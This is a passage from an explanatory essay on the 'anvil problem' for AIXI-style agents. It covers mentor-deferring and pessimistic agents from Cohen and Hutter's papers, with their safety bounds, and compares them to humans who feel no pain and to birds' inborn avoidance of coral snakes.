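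His argument works for false beliefs that are dangerous to test. A robot that expects something terrible at the bottom of a cliff will never go and look. The argument doesn't apply to the belief that edges bring punishment, because the robot can test that belief without falling.

Cohen and colleagues end their paper on the dangers of exploration with a comparison to parenting. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child can recover from its mistakes, which may include a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time they stop, the child should know enough never to mistake a deadly unknown for a harmless one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too.

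Their own contribution to such a theory is an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI would, or lets the mentor act for it. The probability that it defers is

$$p(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}$$

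V is the amount of information that Mentee, k steps ago, expected to gain from following the mentor for m steps, and η sets how readily Mentee defers. The fractions in front sum to at most 1, so p is always a valid probability. Mentee gains information about both the environment and the mentor's behavior.

Cohen and colleagues proved two results that hold for any mentor, expert or not, and any environment, as long as Mentee considers both possible and doesn't look ever further ahead as it ages. First, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and each stretch with the mentor is expected to reduce it. Second, Mentee's expected reward in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same situation.

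They also tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. Others held traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, placed with a probability of 0.2 per square. The mentor had the trap locations and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than agents based on Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 percent of its steps.

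The experiment supports letting someone else explore, but it doesn't test whether a learner can infer an unknown danger. Every agent knew from the start that a square could be empty or hold a wall, a dispenser or a trap, and gave the four possibilities equal probability, whereas a Cartesian learner facing an anvil has no such list of possibilities.

Mentee is not safe overall either, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, since it can destroy itself when acting on its own predictions. For example, Mentee could control the robot that gave a probability of 8/9 to program A, which predicts a reward of 1 for dropping the anvil, and 1/9 to program B, which predicts a reward of 0. The mentor may work beside the anvil for a year without ever dropping it. Mentee becomes very good at predicting the mentor, but it keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the environment, so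 it learns nothing about anvils from the mentor's restraint. When it acts for itself, it drops the anvil because it expects a reward of 0.89 for doing so and only 0.5 otherwise.

### A pessimistic AIXI

The specialist also suggested a way to deal with this case. Researchers had already defined an optimistic AIXI, which explores more because it plans for the best of several possible environments. He thought that reversing the definition might yield a pessimistic AIXI that was easy to control and still very capable, though it would need some prodding to do anything.

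Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out an agent of this kind. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. Then it chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

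M^β is the set of models the robot has kept, and V is the expected reward of policy π under model ν. Program A has a probability of only 0.89, so with β at 0.95 the robot must keep program B as well. In the worst case, dropping the anvil now earns 0, so the robot leaves it alone for a reward of 0.5. With β at 0.8, the robot would keep only program A and drop the anvil.

A mentor pushes the agent. The agent usually defers to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more than the agent's own worst case, and it always defers when every option has a worst case of 0. As with Mentee, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and asks for help only rarely.

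Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, say an anvil landing on the robot, and let μ be the true environment. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Define a second environment that behaves exactly like μ until E happens and pays a reward of 0 forever afterward.
2. If a program can recognize E quickly enough from the history, the agent's set of models includes this second environment. Call its initial probability divided by that of μ the ratio c.
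3. Until E happens, both environments make the same predictions, so the ratio never changes.
4. If β is high enough, the agent therefore always keeps the second environment among its models.
5. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

The one thing that can go wrong is a run of unlucky evidence that makes μ itself look improbable. The chance that the probability of μ ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most a tenth, and the same holds for any other fraction. This gives the bound

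$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ first})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the initial probability of the true environment.

The fixed odds that kept Law 2 from being ruled out for the camera with eight pixels help the learner here. However long the agent survives, its survival can't refute the model in which the anvil brings ruin, and a pessimist only needs that model to remain plausible, even if it never becomes the most probable. The agent never has to understand that it could die. It also doesn't need any partial damage to extrapolate from, so it protects itself as well on a clifftop as it does near a hot pipe.

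The theorem also resolves Rob's worry about what trainers know, because they only need a mentor who won't cause the catastrophe. They don't have to describe the catastrophe or even recognize it. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated, without knowing it is dangerous.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the model of ruin takes 12 more bits than the true one, c is 1/4,096. With w(μ) at 0.5 and β at 0.999999, the agent then has less than a 1 percent chance of causing E first. But if the true environment starts with a probability of 2^-1,200, as a 1,200-bit program would, β has to be closer to 1 than any practical calculation could manage. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose every action for a long initial period, so that the true environment is already probable when the agent takes over, but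 they offer no practical algorithm for complex environments.

The agent is equally wary of good things that have never happened. It won't be the first to try a useful new tool if a simple enough model predicts that the tool will bring ruin, but it can use the tool once the mentor has done so without harm. The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

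In the cliff environment where jumping leads to heaven, such an agent would stay on top unless the mentor jumped, and so would incur the loss that the two-environment argument implies. Designers whose one robot operates near real cliffs would presumably accept this loss.

### Believers in souls

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. Hutter reasons that people historically made the same mistake about themselves, believing in an immaterial soul, and mostly got along fine.

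Critics answered that pain keeps people from harming themselves. One commenter wrote that people felt pain when they damaged their bodies and had a strong instinct to avoid it, whatever they believed about their souls. The essayist Gwern argued that anyone who cites humans as proof that some algorithm must solve the anvil problem without built-in pain first has to show that humans solve it without pain. Gwern thought they don't, since people who feel no pain may poke themselves in the eye to amuse others, jump off a roof to impress friends, or walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg.

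Wyeth replied that he did not have such people in mind and that Hutter probably didn't either. He agreed that building in something like pain would be wise. Without it, engineers would have to protect AIXI while it learned enough about the world to protect its own hardware. But he thought a sufficiently smart agent single-mindedly pursuing its goal would not damage itself in these ways even without pain sensors.

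Hutter's example shows that a creature can be wrong about its own nature and still protect itself. But the critics are right that it can't show that the creature inferred the danger of total destruction from partial damage, because pain and fear would have kept believers away from cliffs whatever they had inferred.

Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* offers an account of where pain comes from. Many systems learn at two levels. The outer level learns from final outcomes such as death or bankruptcy, which are accurate but slow and uninformative. A company that makes billions of decisions and then goes bankrupt has received one bit of information about all of them. The inner level learns quickly from signals that may be misleading. The outer level gradually corrects those signals by eliminating the learners that had bad ones.

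On this account, the deaths of others shaped a long line of our ancestors, although no person ever learned from their own death. This is a way around the reply's central difficulty, which is that an agent has no record of its own destruction. A single AIXI has no ancestors, so its designers would have to supply the warnings that evolution supplied to us.

### People who feel no pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition. In some forms, patients also cannot sweat. Case reports agree that injuries begin very early. *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis* describes a five-year-old girl and her two-year-old brother who began chewing their fingers and biting their tongues when their teeth came in. Both had lost parts of their fingers and toes, and a physician had suggested pulling out all their teeth. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion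 in the non-coding region* describes a boy who was burned at 15 months without apparent pain and later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head.

Older children get hurt too. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* covers ten children treated at two Paris hospitals between 2010 and 2024. Six had the inherited condition, and four had lost feeling from other causes. They had fractures, dislocations and destroyed joints. Such injuries usually follow minor accidents and go unnoticed, and they can cause severe disability if untreated.

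These reports don't show how often people without pain come to harm. Doctors see the patients who get injured, and data on how common such injuries are is lacking, according to the Paris series. There is even less evidence on deaths. Two other affected relatives of the burned boy had died, but the report gives no cause. The best-known death, which James Cox and colleagues reported in 2006, is that of a boy in northern Pakistan who put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house.

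*Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder* notes some association between the form without sweating and intellectual disability, so a lack of pain may not explain all of the self-injury. Two other cases suggest that the lack of pain still explains much of it. Akhaddar and Malih (2014), in *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain*, describe a 13-year-old of normal mental development who was missing part of a finger and a toe and had neglected, infected wounds. *Self-mutilation of the Fifth Finger in an Infant* describes a baby with no such genetic condition who mutilated a finger after surgery injured the nerve supplying it.

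Instruction helps with some of this. The older children whom Cox and colleagues examined could not feel pain, but they had worked out what should hurt and even acted as if in pain after a football tackle. Xia's training would give AIXI roughly the same knowledge, which did not reliably protect the children. Protection by others also has limits. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis*, a report on a four-year-old who had pulled out his own teeth, notes that patients chew their tongues, lips and fingers even when others shield them from outside harm.

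Pain tells a person that something is wrong and makes the person want it to stop. Children who cannot feel pain lack both the information and the motivation. Wyeth's argument is about the motivation. An agent that cares only about a distant goal might protect its arms because it will need them, which a toddler without pain does not do. But planning alone will not reveal a cracked ankle that doesn't hurt and that nobody can see. In AIXI, the motivation corresponds to reward and the information to observation. A very capable AIXI might do without reward sensors for damage, but it would still need observations that showed the damage.

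The medical evidence therefore supports Gwern's claim about children but does not settle Wyeth's claim about very capable agents. It mainly concerns the first step of the reply, that damage leaves traces in the learner's percepts. These children have repeated accidents, and too little of what happens reaches them in a form they can learn from.

Evolution can also reduce sensitivity to pain. African mole-rats feel certain kinds of pain less or not at all, and Lewin explains in *The evolutionary history of nerve growth factor and nociception* that this is because selection changed the relevant genes many millions of years ago. So pain is not a neutral measure of damage even in nature, and designers of artificial pain would have to decide which kinds of damage should hurt and how much.

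### Deadly prey

Coral snakes pose the anvil problem for birds. Many coral snakes have bright red, yellow and black rings, and their bite can kill a predator. A bird can't learn to avoid them from a fatal bite, because it has no bad experience to remember before the attack and is dead afterward. Yet the bright rings seem useful to the snake only if predators avoid them.

One explanation is that the birds don't have to learn. In 1975, the biologist Susan Smith reported an experiment with turquoise-browed motmots, Central American birds that eat small reptiles. She had raised them by hand, so they had never encountered a snake. When she offered them painted wooden models, they avoided those with yellow and red rings but readily attacked those with green and blue rings or with yellow and red lengthwise stripes. The birds avoided only the combination of colors and rings that coral snakes have.

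The other explanation is closer to Xia's training. Some ringed snakes are only mildly venomous, and a predator that attacks one gets sick but survives. It then avoids everything with similar rings, including the deadly snakes. On this hypothesis, called Mertensian mimicry after the herpetologist Robert Mertens, the deadly species benefits from resembling the milder one because predators that attack the deadly species die before they can learn to avoid it.

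Smith's experiment is direct evidence for inborn avoidance in the species she tested, though it doesn't show that other predators share it. The mild-teacher hypothesis has less support. It is plausible where deadly and mildly venomous ringed snakes live together, but it assumes that predators can't learn from encounters with deadly snakes, and some may survive a bite or narrowly escape one. Predators that inherit an avoidance of the pattern also don't need to learn it from mildly venomous snakes.

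The two explanations apply to different parts of the reply from partial damage. A predator that survives harm from a mildly venomous snake extends the lesson to a lethal snake that looks the same. This extension from partial damage to destruction is the third step, and it works only because the two snakes look alike. A robot can't learn about a deadly anvil this way unless its designers first arrange a milder one. The motmots avoid the danger without the first three steps, so they are evidence for a built-in fear and not for the inference.

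Xia proposes giving AIXItl something like the motmots' fear of coral snakes. Designers would delete every program in which good reward continues after percepts that reliably signal imminent death, and divide the probability among the remaining programs. Rob asks whether designers are supposed to work out in advance every sequence of pixels that a webcam might show just before the robot is destroyed. Evolution had an easier task with the motmots, because coral snakes have kept much the same rings for a very long time. Designers could probably delete such programs for one particular anvil in one particular laboratory, but they couldn't do it for every object that might fall on the robot.
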